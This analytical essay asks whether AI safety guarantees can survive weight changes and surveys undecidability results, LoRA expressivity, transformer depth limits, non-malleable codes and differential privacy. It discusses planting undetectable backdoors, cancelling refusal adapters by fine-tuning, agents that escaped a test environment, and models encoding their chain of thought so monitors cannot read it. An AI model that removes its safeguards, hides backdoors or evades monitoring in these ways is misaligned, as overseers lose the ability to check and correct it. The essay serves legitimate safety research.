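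A released language model has a fixed precision and a maximum input length, so its behavioral properties are decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues note that even if a model always halts, an agent that runs it in a loop may never halt. Rice's theorem can apply to such a system if it also has unlimited storage, which actual computers lack. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, acknowledge that a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so undecidability strictly doesn't apply to it. They reply that nobody could check so many states, which is true, but the obstacle is then the amount of computation required.

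### Undecidability arguments about alignment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, is an early argument of this kind. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and concluded that strict containment would require an infeasible simulation. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot settle such questions in general, and concludes that deciding whether a machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible.

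Rice's theorem applies only to traits that depend on what a program computes, not on how it runs. Kang and Kim, who wrote in November 2026 about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment that July, do not use the theorem because escape is a property of the run. Two programs can return identical outputs even if only one of them escapes along the way. Kang and Kim instead reduce from the halting problem by building a program that simulates an arbitrary machine and then runs a program that escapes. If the simulation neither causes an escape nor prevents a later one, the combined program escapes exactly when the simulated machine halts. So no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will escape.

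**Systems that always halt.** Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to alignment, which they define with a judge function that approves or rejects each output. They propose building AI systems that always halt, which they say makes alignment decidable. This is true only if the inputs also have a maximum length. For example, a program $r$ could take a number $n$, run program $a$ on input $i$ for at most $n$ steps, and output 1 if $a$ has finished and 0 otherwise. $r$ halts on every input, but it always outputs 0 exactly if $a$ never halts on $i$. So no algorithm can decide "always outputs 0", even for programs that are certain to halt. Their conclusion is correct for the networks in their own example, which have inputs of fixed size.

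They also suggest a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default. This is a sound way around Rice's theorem because nobody has to analyze the model. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), recommends building alignment into the architecture this way instead of imposing it on a finished model. The filter does not help against an unbounded adversary, who can delete it.

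**Systems that modify themselves.** Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, comes closest to fine-tuning by asking whether a system stays safe after it next modifies itself. The main theorem shows that, for a fixed update rule and under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide which programs have the same safety status before and after the update. A corollary makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe afterwards.

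The corollary does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the update produces a program that keeps the old behavior on input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs. No program is safe after that update, so if we know a program is safe now, we also know it will become unsafe. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because it can be impossible to find out whether the program is safe before the update, which the corollary assumes we already know.

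The corollary does hold for some other update rules. Suppose the update produces a program that ignores its input, searches for any input on which the old program outputs 1, and halts if it finds one. Applying this update to $r$, which is known to halt on every input, gives a program that halts exactly when $a$ halts on $i$. No algorithm can predict in every case whether that happens.

Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. If every update adds 2 to all of a program's outputs, its behavior never stops changing, but outputs that were even at the start stay even. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem but limits self-improvement.

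The paper also argues, in reply to Melo and colleagues, that considering only finite systems does not avoid undecidability. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary requirement holds in all finite systems, whatever their size. But a network with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision has only finitely many settings, so the theorem matters only if modifications can enlarge the system without limit.

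*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. This is right in the sense that if a system can run any program it receives, no algorithm can predict for every input whether it will halt. But we can still prove that such a system has specific properties. For example, if we add a filter that deletes a particular word from everything the system outputs, we can be certain that the word will never appear.

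**Whether undecidability rules out verifying a particular model.** Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that alignment cannot be formally certified over unlimited input domains, because the problem is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Großmann (2026) cites these results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* but cautions that they describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Kang and Kim call it a misreading to conclude from undecidability that a particular program cannot be proved safe.

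"Undecidable" describes a question about infinitely many programs. For a single model, the answer is yes or no, so one of two very short programs, "print yes" and "print no", is correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and a proof can settle that. In any given consistent formal theory, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. If every safe program had a proof, one could solve the halting problem by searching for a proof and a violation in parallel, since one search would always succeed. But this doesn't show that any particular model is one of the unprovable ones.

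Kang and Kim describe the usual form of such a proof. The proof identifies an invariant, a condition that holds when the program starts, survives every step the program can take, and rules out a violation. An invariant is closed under the program's steps, just as a property that survives every allowed update is closed under changes to the weights. The method works because the code permits only certain steps, whereas an unbounded adversary can make any change to the weights.

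## Which functions weight changes can reach

The proof shows that any property that survives every weight change is trivial, but only relative to $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions the architecture can compute. If no function in $\mathcal{F}$ gave a working answer to any dangerous query, "never gives a working answer to a dangerous query" would survive every weight change, and a developer could safely promise it. How much the claim rules out therefore depends on what $\mathcal{F}$ contains. If an adversary can make only some weight changes, it also depends on how much of $\mathcal{F}$ those changes can reach.

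### Universal approximation and fixed size

The best-known result about what networks can compute is the universal approximation theorem. Its simplest form concerns a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units,

$$y_n(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function such as ReLU. Take any continuous function $h$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error $\varepsilon > 0$. In the version that Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, use, some width $n$ and some weights keep $y_n$ within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ on every input in the set. This works for any of the usual choices of $\phi$ that is not a polynomial.

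The required width depends on $h$ and $\varepsilon$, but a released network has a fixed size. For example, with ReLU units and a single input, the graph of $y_n$ consists of at most $n+1$ straight pieces. A straight piece over an interval of length $\ell$ differs from $x^2$ by at least $\ell^2/8$ somewhere, so the maximum error between 0 and 1 is at least $1/(8(n+1)^2)$. With nine units, this lower bound is 0.00125. The property "differs from $x^2$ by more than 0.001 somewhere between 0 and 1" therefore survives every change to the weights of a nine-unit network. With 13 units, the same property is nontrivial because some weights reduce the error to about 0.0009.

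A network of fixed size can compute only a limited number of functions. If it has $N$ weights of $b$ bits each, the weights have $2^{bN}$ possible settings, so the network can compute at most $2^{bN}$ functions. For 7 billion weights of 16 bits, the exponent is about $10^{11}$. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{15}$ possible three-token inputs. There are $2^{10^{15}}$ ways to assign a yes or a no to each of these inputs, and the model can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

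Most of the missing functions, though, are tables of answers with no pattern, and the count doesn't identify any of them. Functions that take few steps to compute need much smaller networks. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) cites a result that a network of size about $T^2$ can compute any yes-or-no function that a computer can evaluate in time $T$.

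A safety guarantee would require that no change to the weights could produce a function that gives a dangerous answer. This requirement usually isn't met, because most released models had the same architecture before their developers added refusals.

### Changing only some of the weights

A provider might hope to keep dangerous functions out of reach by letting customers adjust only a few numbers. LoRA, which Microsoft and Thinking Machines use, limits training in this way. It freezes a layer's $D \times D$ weight matrix $W$, where $D$ is the layer's width, and adds the product of a $D \times R$ matrix and an $R \times D$ matrix. The customer therefore trains about $2DR$ numbers instead of $D^2$. $R$ is the rank of the change, and a low rank means the change acts in only a few directions.

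However, low-rank changes in successive layers can combine into a change of higher rank. Suppose two linear layers of width 2 each leave their input unchanged, and the goal is to double the first coordinate and triple the second. A rank-1 change to one layer cannot do this, because changing both coordinates independently requires rank 2. But a rank-1 change to the first layer can double the first coordinate, and another to the second layer can triple the second coordinate.

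Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, extend this idea to ReLU networks. Their frozen network, the one that LoRA starts from, has $L$ layers of width $D$. The target is a network of the same width with $\bar{L}$ layers, and each target layer gets a group of $M = \lfloor L/\bar{L} \rfloor$ frozen layers to imitate it. On a bounded set of inputs, large enough biases keep every ReLU in the first $M-1$ layers of a group switched on, so those layers are linear. The $M$ changes of rank $R$ can then combine into a change of rank up to $MR$. If

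$$R \ge \frac{D}{M},$$

some adapters and biases make the frozen network compute exactly the same function as the target. The theorem holds with probability 1 when both networks have random weights from continuous distributions.

For a frozen network of width 4,096 with 32 layers and a target with 8 layers, $M = 4$ and the required rank is $4{,}096/4 = 1{,}024$. The adapters then contain about 268 million numbers, half as many as the frozen network's weight matrices and twice as many as the target's. This rank is much higher than people normally use, but it covers the worst case, in which the frozen network has nothing in common with the target. A lower rank is enough when the two are similar. For instance, if a developer added refusals with an adapter of rank 16, another adapter of rank 16 can cancel it exactly.

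Zeng and Lee prove that weight changes with a rank of half the model's width, or 2,048 at width 4,096, are enough to turn one transformer into another of the same size. Their analysis leaves out skip connections, which real transformers use to add a layer's input to its output.

Normalization layers offer even less to adjust. They multiply each unit's input by one number and add another, so they cannot mix information from different units. Even so, *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that tuning these numbers in a random ReLU network can reproduce a smaller network exactly. In the basic construction, two random layers replace each target layer of width $d$, with $d^2$ units between them. Large shifts keep the ReLUs on, so the pair multiplies its input by $W_2 \Gamma W_1$, where $\Gamma$ holds the $d^2$ adjustable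 scales. Matching the target's $d \times d$ matrix gives $d^2$ linear equations in $d^2$ unknowns, which have a solution with probability 1.

The price is size. A random network of width $d'$ and depth $l'$ can reproduce any target of width $d$ and depth $l$ if

$$d'l' \ge 2d^2 l, \qquad d' \ge d, \qquad l' \ge 2l,$$

where skip connections let extra depth make up for a lack of width. At width 4,096 and 32 layers, this covers 8-layer targets only up to width 90. LoRA at rank 1,024 covers 8-layer targets of the full width.

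Williams and colleagues go further and tune only the biases. They prove that a random network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function this way, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if the layer is wide enough. A very wide random layer contains, by chance, units close to those needed to approximate the function, and strongly negative biases switch off the rest. Williams and colleagues call the widths in their proof "exceedingly massive", so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network of ordinary size.

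In their experiments, much smaller layers were enough. They took one network with 32,000 hidden units and random weights, and trained separate biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. On most of the tasks this did about as well as training all 25 million parameters, though it was significantly worse on one.

The counting bound applies to these restricted methods too. An adapter with 40,000 16-bit numbers can reach at most $2^{640{,}000}$ functions from a given model, a negligible share of what full fine-tuning might reach. Yet Gröger and colleagues' bias adapters, one about that size, matched LoRA on average. So we can't reliably tell whether a restriction excludes the functions that matter from how many it excludes.

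Which weights stay fixed can matter more than how many. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a random network stays fixed, no change to the later layers can make the network equal to a typical one-layer target, even though almost all the weights are adjustable. One reason is that a layer can discard information. If the first layer outputs all zeros for two different inputs, the network gives both inputs the same answer whatever the later layers do. Giving those two inputs the same answer is then a nontrivial property that no change to the later layers can remove. Only a provider that keeps the weights private can enforce a restriction on which weights change.

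### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

These theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them depends on the training method and the starting weights.

Abbe and Sandon prove that if some algorithm can efficiently learn a family of yes-or-no functions from examples, a network of polynomial size can learn the same family almost as accurately through stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Here, "efficiently" means that the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially with the length of the input, and SGD takes one step per example. The network's starting weights are specially constructed so that the training steps carry out the original algorithm inside the network. They don't depend on which function in the family the network has to learn.

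The result fails for gradient descent that averages over all examples at each step. Abbe and Sandon show this with parities, where the label depends on whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Different secret subsets give uncorrelated labels, so the averaged gradient is almost the same for all of them, and a tiny amount of noise hides the difference. For large enough $n$, a polynomial-size network trained this way on $n$-bit inputs for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps does hardly better than guessing. Suitable weights exist, since small networks can compute every parity, but only the other training method reaches them.

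Abbe and Sandon's theorem shows that a developer cannot prove a model safe from retraining merely from the fact that the attacker uses gradient descent. The proof would also have to use something about the released weights, or about the attacker's method or budget. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a released model every learnable function, because nobody builds language models with the starting weights it assumes.

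Starting weights also affect the outcome in ordinary networks. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers first on randomly chosen labels and then on the correct ones. With plain SGD, ResNet18, a standard network, fitted all the correct training labels both from this bad start and from a random start. However, its accuracy on new images was 84.8% from the random start and only 56.0% from the bad one. From the bad start, training found the nearest weights that fitted the data, moving the weights a distance of only about 0.2 times their final length, compared with 0.95 from the random start.

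Common additions to SGD removed most of the damage. With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, accuracy was 89.2% from a random start and 89.0% from the bad one. With a penalty on large weights and randomly altered copies of the images, it was 94.7% and 94.2%. These experiments did not involve safeguards, but they suggest caution about defenses that rely on a bad starting point, such as networks built so that gradients vanish, because the attacker chooses how to train from the weights the developer provides.

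### A limit that no fine-tuning removes

Some limits come from the architecture and hold for every setting of the weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and one forward pass, the computation that produces one token, goes through each layer once. Longer inputs give each layer more work in parallel but don't add layers.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that Merrill and Sabharwal published in 2023. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and computes with $O(\log n)$-bit numbers on inputs of length $n$, then circuits in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can compute the result of one forward pass. As $n$ grows, the depth of these circuits stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially. Their gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and can take any number of inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* adds that any fixed number of passes stays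 within the same class.

Combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects into one seems to need more depth. If only the 60 "even" rearrangements are allowed, random guessing is right one time in 60. When He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, models that wrote down the running result after each item solved every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those notes. Models trained without notes did well on short lists but failed as the lists grew, and models with more layers handled longer lists before failing.

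The claim that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits cannot do this task at every length depends on the conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0 \ne \mathsf{NC}^1$, where $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture as widely believed. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another example. If a similar conjecture holds, one pass cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a graph.

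Such limits are hard to prove without relying on conjectures because a proof has to cover every possible setting of the weights. Lance Fortnow makes this point about the P versus NP problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no set of weights lets a network efficiently solve problems such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. Fortnow sees no good way to show this.

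**Step-by-step output.** Language models usually get around the one-pass limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the computation gets deeper as the text gets longer. The main result, from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) as summarized in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), is that a constant-depth transformer can use $T$ steps to simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. However, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the transformer stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The same paper finds that widening a fixed-depth transformer is likely to help only if the width grows faster than any polynomial.

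The one-pass limit survives fine-tuning because it does not depend on the weights. It applies to every function in $\mathcal{F}$, so it is a trivial property in the proof's sense, like the threshold unit's inability to compute XOR.

The limit rarely helps with safety. Many harmful outputs, such as a dangerous recipe the model has memorized, don't need a long chain of dependent calculations. When a task does need one, the user can let the model write out its steps, without changing any weights. Someone with a copy of the model can also add layers. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, so it doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. Real models have a fixed maximum input length, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

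The limit could matter for monitoring a model's reasoning. He et al. prove that on tasks beyond the reach of shallow circuits, no transformer can keep its full accuracy on long inputs if its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content. This holds however the model was trained, so fine-tuning cannot teach a model to do all such work in one pass without relying on its chain of thought. But the chain need not be honest or readable, so fine-tuning could still teach the model to write its steps in a code that a human monitor doesn't understand.

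### Why an expressive architecture can still give a safe model

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from expressive power, namely that every useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically, even if nobody modifies it. The central proof has four steps.

1. Almost every smooth function is full of points where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output.
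2. Real tasks require functions of this kind, as shown by adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make serious mistakes.
3. A universal approximator can approximate any continuous function, including these.
4. So any useful universal approximator must have such failures throughout its input space.

Step 3 is about an architecture, which can compute a catastrophic function with *some* weights, while Step 4 is about a network with particular weights. A class that contains unsafe functions can also contain safe ones, as the threshold unit's does. The fine-tuning argument requires only that the class contain unsafe functions, because the adversary can pick one of them.

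Step 2 is supposed to close this gap by showing that a useful model must be unstable. Adversarial examples show that many trained networks are unstable, but not that every network that does the task well must be, or that the task itself requires it. People still recognize the slightly altered images in these examples correctly, so the right answer has not changed.

Step 1 misdescribes the theorem by Hassler Whitney that Yao relies on. Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has singularities only along curves, with isolated points called cusps. These singularities are not dense, nor are they sudden jumps in the output. Yao also argues that a randomly chosen large network is almost certain to be catastrophic. Even if that were true, the same would not follow for a trained network, because it is not chosen at random.

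The paper's numbers for ReLU networks depend on counting the boundaries where units switch on or off as catastrophes. The slope changes at such a boundary, but the output does not jump. If a network averages 100 ReLU units, each with an input weight vector of length 1, moving the input by 0.01 changes each unit's output, and therefore the average, by at most 0.01, however many boundaries the input crosses. Yao estimates that over 40% of the input space of a network with 100 units and two inputs is "catastrophically unstable" at a distance of 0.01. The paper also calculates a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003 parameters or units. By that standard, even the one-weight model $f_\theta(x) = \theta$ is too complex to be safe, although its output never changes with its input.

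## Guarantees that do survive unlimited modification

Some proven guarantees hold even when the person making the changes has unlimited time and computing power. Each of the three below drops a premise of the impossibility proof, so none is a counterexample. The dropped premise determines whether the developer of an open-weight model could use the same approach.

### Three copies and a majority vote

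*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, so that it can get any loan approved by slightly changing the application in a way only it knows. The bank cannot detect the backdoor but might hope to damage it by training the model a little more.

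Theorem 5.7 of the paper shows that this can fail completely. Given any network $N$ with a yes-or-no output, the company can build a network $N'$ that computes the same function, is about three times as large, and does not change under gradient descent, however many steps the bank takes. The construction has two parts:

1. Put three copies of $N$ side by side and give them all the same input.
2. Add one output unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, each 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when

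$$1 \cdot v_1 + 1 \cdot v_2 + 1 \cdot v_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

We can prove that the gradient is zero by changing one weight and holding the others fixed. If the weight is inside a copy, only that copy's output can change. The other two copies still agree and outvote it, however large the change.

If the weight is in the output unit, all three copies still agree, so their sum is 0 or 3. The threshold of $\frac{3}{2}$ can move anywhere between 0 and 3 and still separate the two cases. One of the three coefficients can also fall from 1 to just above $-\frac{1}{2}$, because the other two still add up to 2.

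So for every input, the output stays constant when any single weight changes slightly, and its derivative with respect to each weight is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is zero too. The update is then

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot 0 = \theta,$$

and the next step starts from exactly the same weights. Every behavioral property of $N'$ survives, whether it is a backdoor or a safeguard.

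**Threshold outputs.** The proof requires copies that output exactly 0 or 1. A threshold unit's output is constant except where it jumps between these values, so a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change even a single copy's output. The vote is needed for inputs right at a jump, where such a change can flip a copy's output.

A language model outputs probabilities, which vary smoothly with the weights, and a majority vote among three copies is not defined for probabilities. The developer could average the copies' outputs instead, but each copy would then receive a third of its usual gradient, and an attacker could restore the original training exactly by tripling the step size.

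Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for every loss function, but the chain-rule argument covers only losses that depend on the weights through the network's outputs. The loss $\frac{1}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2$ depends on the weights directly. An adversary can use it to reach any chosen weights $\theta'$ in one step, and its gradient is zero only if the weights already equal $\theta'$.

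A network can compute "not both inputs are 1" by majority vote among three copies of a threshold unit. Each copy wrongly outputs 1 on (1,1) if its bias exceeds 2. Raising one copy's bias to 1,000 doesn't change the network's output, because the other two outvote it. But raising two copies' biases to 2.1 makes the network output 1 on (1,1). A simpler change is to set the output unit's threshold to 0, which makes the network output 1 for every input.

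The theorem allows unlimited data and steps, but only one kind of update. Anyone who holds the weights can make other kinds. Even an automatic search like Gan and Isola's, which changes all the weights at random without using gradients, can alter two copies at once. A fine-tuning service could enforce the restriction, but its customers would be paying for training that has no effect.

### Codes that resist tampering

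Cryptographers met the same limit when they tried to protect stored data. *Non-Malleable Codes* (Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs, 2010) considers a device, such as a card that signs documents, with a secret $s$ in its memory. An attacker can alter the memory and then watch how the device behaves. To prevent this from revealing the secret, the device stores an encoded version, $c = \mathrm{Enc}(s)$. The attacker replaces $c$ with $f(c)$, and the device decodes the result.

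A code is non-malleable against a family $F$ of tampering functions if, whenever an $f$ in $F$ tampers with an encoding of a message $s$, the result decodes to either $s$ or something unrelated to $s$. More precisely, each $f$ must have a probability distribution $D_f$ over messages and a special symbol "same", and $D_f$ can't depend on $s$. For every $s$, drawing from $D_f$ and replacing "same" with $s$ must give almost exactly the same distribution of results as applying $f$ to an encoding of $s$ and decoding it.

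Non-malleability rules out controlled edits to the secret $s$, such as flipping one bit and keeping the rest. An attacker can still destroy $s$ by overwriting the memory with another valid codeword, which no code can prevent or detect, but the new content is then unrelated to $s$. The equivalent guarantee for a language model would be that an attacker can swap the model for an unrelated one but cannot remove its refusals and keep everything else.

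A non-malleable code can protect against only a restricted set of tampering functions. The encoding and decoding procedures are public, so an unrestricted function could decode the codeword $c$, flip the last bit of the message and encode the result. The unbounded adversary in the fine-tuning proof does much the same thing to a model's weights.

However, this tampering function depends on the code. If we fix the family $F$ first and choose the code afterwards, a suitable code exists unless $F$ is enormous. There are $2^{n 2^n}$ functions that turn $n$ bits into $n$ bits. Cheraghchi and Guruswami (2013), in *Capacity of Non-Malleable Codes*, prove that for any $\alpha < 1$ and any family of at most

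$$2^{2^{\alpha n}}$$

functions, there are codes that resist the whole family and still carry nearly $(1-\alpha)n$ bits of message in $n$ bits of storage. The theorem is about large $n$, but a small case gives an idea of the sizes. With $n = 20$ and $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$, the family may contain $2^{1{,}024}$ functions, out of $2^{20{,}971{,}520}$ in total.

One family that meets this condition is all tampering that acts on the two halves of the codeword separately. In *Non-Malleable Coding Against Bit-wise and Split-State Tampering*, Cheraghchi and Guruswami (2013) give the example of a codeword split across two storage devices, each with an attacker who cannot see the other device. Each attacker can compute anything and change their own half in any way, but neither can decode the message, because decoding needs both halves. The best codes against this family carry about $n/2$ bits of message.

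A non-malleable code has to stop an attacker from changing the message in a controlled way, even if the attacker learns nothing about it. Hiding the message from both attackers doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first half of the encoding is a random string $L$ and the second half is $R = L \oplus s$, which has a 1 wherever $L$ and the message $s$ differ. Each half alone looks completely random, but an attacker who flips the last bit of $L$ also flips the last bit of the decoded message.

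Another option is to limit the tamperer's computing power. Faust, Mukherjee and colleagues (2014) show that for any polynomial size limit fixed in advance, some efficient code resists every tampering circuit within that limit. No efficient code resists all efficient tampering, because a tamperer can decode the message, flip a bit and re-encode it with hardly more computation than normal use of the code requires.

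Ball, Dachman-Soled and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Malleable Codes for Small-Depth Circuits* that if a code resists a class of circuits, those circuits cannot decode and re-encode it. Their code resists polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a small multiple of $\log n / \log\log n$. Extending this to greater depths would show that polynomial-time computation is more powerful than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the circuits of logarithmic depth, which nobody had proved at the time.

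A guarantee of this kind therefore needs a tamperer who is weaker than the device's owner, but with an open-weight model they are the same person. Anyone who runs the model must be able to decode its weights, so they can keep the decoded copy and edit it. Dziembowski and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can alter the card's memory but not the circuit that decodes it.

**Adding numbers without seeing the codeword.** The fine-tuning proof has the adversary add $\theta' - \theta$ to the weights, which requires knowing $\theta$. That requirement matters because algebraic manipulation detection codes, which Dziembowski and colleagues use as a building block, detect tampering by an attacker who can add any numbers to the codeword but has to choose them without seeing it.

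A simple version works with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$. To store $s$, the device picks a random $r$ and stores $s$, $r$ and $t = r^3 + sr$. When it reads the memory, it checks that the third number still matches the first two. If an attacker has added $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the three numbers, the check succeeds only if

$$3b\,r^2 + (3b^2 + a)\,r + (b^3 + ab + sb - c) = 0 \pmod p.$$

If $a$ or $b$ is nonzero, at most two values of $r$ satisfy this equation. If both are zero, it holds only when $c$ is also zero, which means the attacker has changed nothing. So the device detects any change with probability at least $1 - 2/p$, even if the attacker knows $s$ and has unlimited computing power.

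For any other valid codeword, some choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ would turn the stored numbers into it, but the attacker doesn't know which choice. Someone who can read $r$ can work it out immediately, and everyone can read the weights of an open-weight model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy survives every change to the weights, including overwriting all of them. It limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in the data. Let $M$ be a training procedure that takes a dataset, makes some random choices and outputs weights. Then $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

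$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible results and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the limit on step size in the earlier proof.) With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a person's record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. With $\varepsilon = 2$, it can make an outcome up to 7.4 times as likely.

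*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) illustrates the idea with a 1965 survey method for sensitive yes-or-no questions. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer according to the second flip. A person whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A "yes" on the form is only weak evidence about the person, and processing the form afterwards can't make that evidence stronger.

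**Why later changes do not matter.** The same holds for a model's weights. Suppose somebody modifies the released weights with any procedure $g$, such as fine-tuning on their own data. For any set $S$ of final models, let $T$ be the set of released weights that $g$ turns into a model in $S$. Then

$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in T] = e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[g(M(D')) \in S].$$

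The two equalities follow from the definition of $T$, and the inequality holds because $M$ is differentially private. If $g$ makes random choices, the argument holds for each outcome of those choices, and therefore on average.

This property is called immunity to post-processing. The proof doesn't limit the amount of data or compute, the number of steps or the kind of change. It requires only that $g$ be the same procedure whether the original dataset was $D$ or $D'$, so the person modifying the model cannot consult the private data.

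The impossibility proof applies to properties of a function or a setting of the weights. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) instead describes differential privacy as "a property of the data access mechanism". A particular list of weights is neither private nor non-private, since two developers could publish identical weights when only one of them had used a private procedure. The last step of the proof, which concludes that the modified weights have the property $P$, therefore makes no sense for differential privacy.

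For the same reason, differential privacy guarantees very little about how a modified model behaves. The South Korean company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot on people's messages, and the chatbot repeated private conversations to other users. Anyone who fine-tunes a differentially private model on such messages can get the same result. The original guarantee would still hold, because it covers only what the original training data contributed.

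Differential privacy also doesn't keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Dwork and Roth describe a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A private analysis should reach the same conclusion, because that conclusion doesn't depend on any one patient. Similarly, a privately trained model can learn how to make a poison if enough documents in its training data explain it.

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight language model with 1 billion weights, which it trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) gives a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$, with an extra $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ on the right-hand side of the inequality, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

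Suppose that, after some modification, the model would have a one-in-a-billion chance of reciting a certain passage if the training data had not included the sequence containing it. With that sequence included, the chance is at most about 7.5 in a billion.

The guarantee is weaker for text that occurs more than once, because each copy counts as a separate record. The training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven records, the factor $e^{2}$ becomes $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so the one-in-a-billion chance could rise to about one in a thousand.

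In practice the model seems to do much better than that. The developers took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while all the ordinary Gemma models sometimes did. But they ran this test on the released model, and only the mathematical bound carries over to everything people make from it.

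The guarantee greatly reduces capability. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Its developers estimate that it is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

An alternative that takes less compute is to pretrain a model normally and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, but this protects only the fine-tuning data. As *VaultGemma* notes, it does not erase what the model memorized during pretraining, and anyone with the weights can try to extract that.

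### Using the private data again

The post-processing proof fails if the later training uses the original private data. The procedure $g$ then depends on whether the dataset is $D$ or $D'$, so the set $T$ is no longer the same on both sides of the inequality.

If the second round of training is itself differentially private, the two values of $\varepsilon$ add up. For two independent runs, the probability of getting a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one record multiplies the first by at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and the second by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, so it multiplies the product by at most

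$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}.$$

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) also covers runs that depend on the results of earlier ones, as fine-tuning does when it starts from the weights a previous run produced. If Google trained VaultGemma again on the same data with $\varepsilon = 1$, the total $\varepsilon$ would be 3, and one sequence could make an outcome about 20 times as likely instead of 7.4 times.

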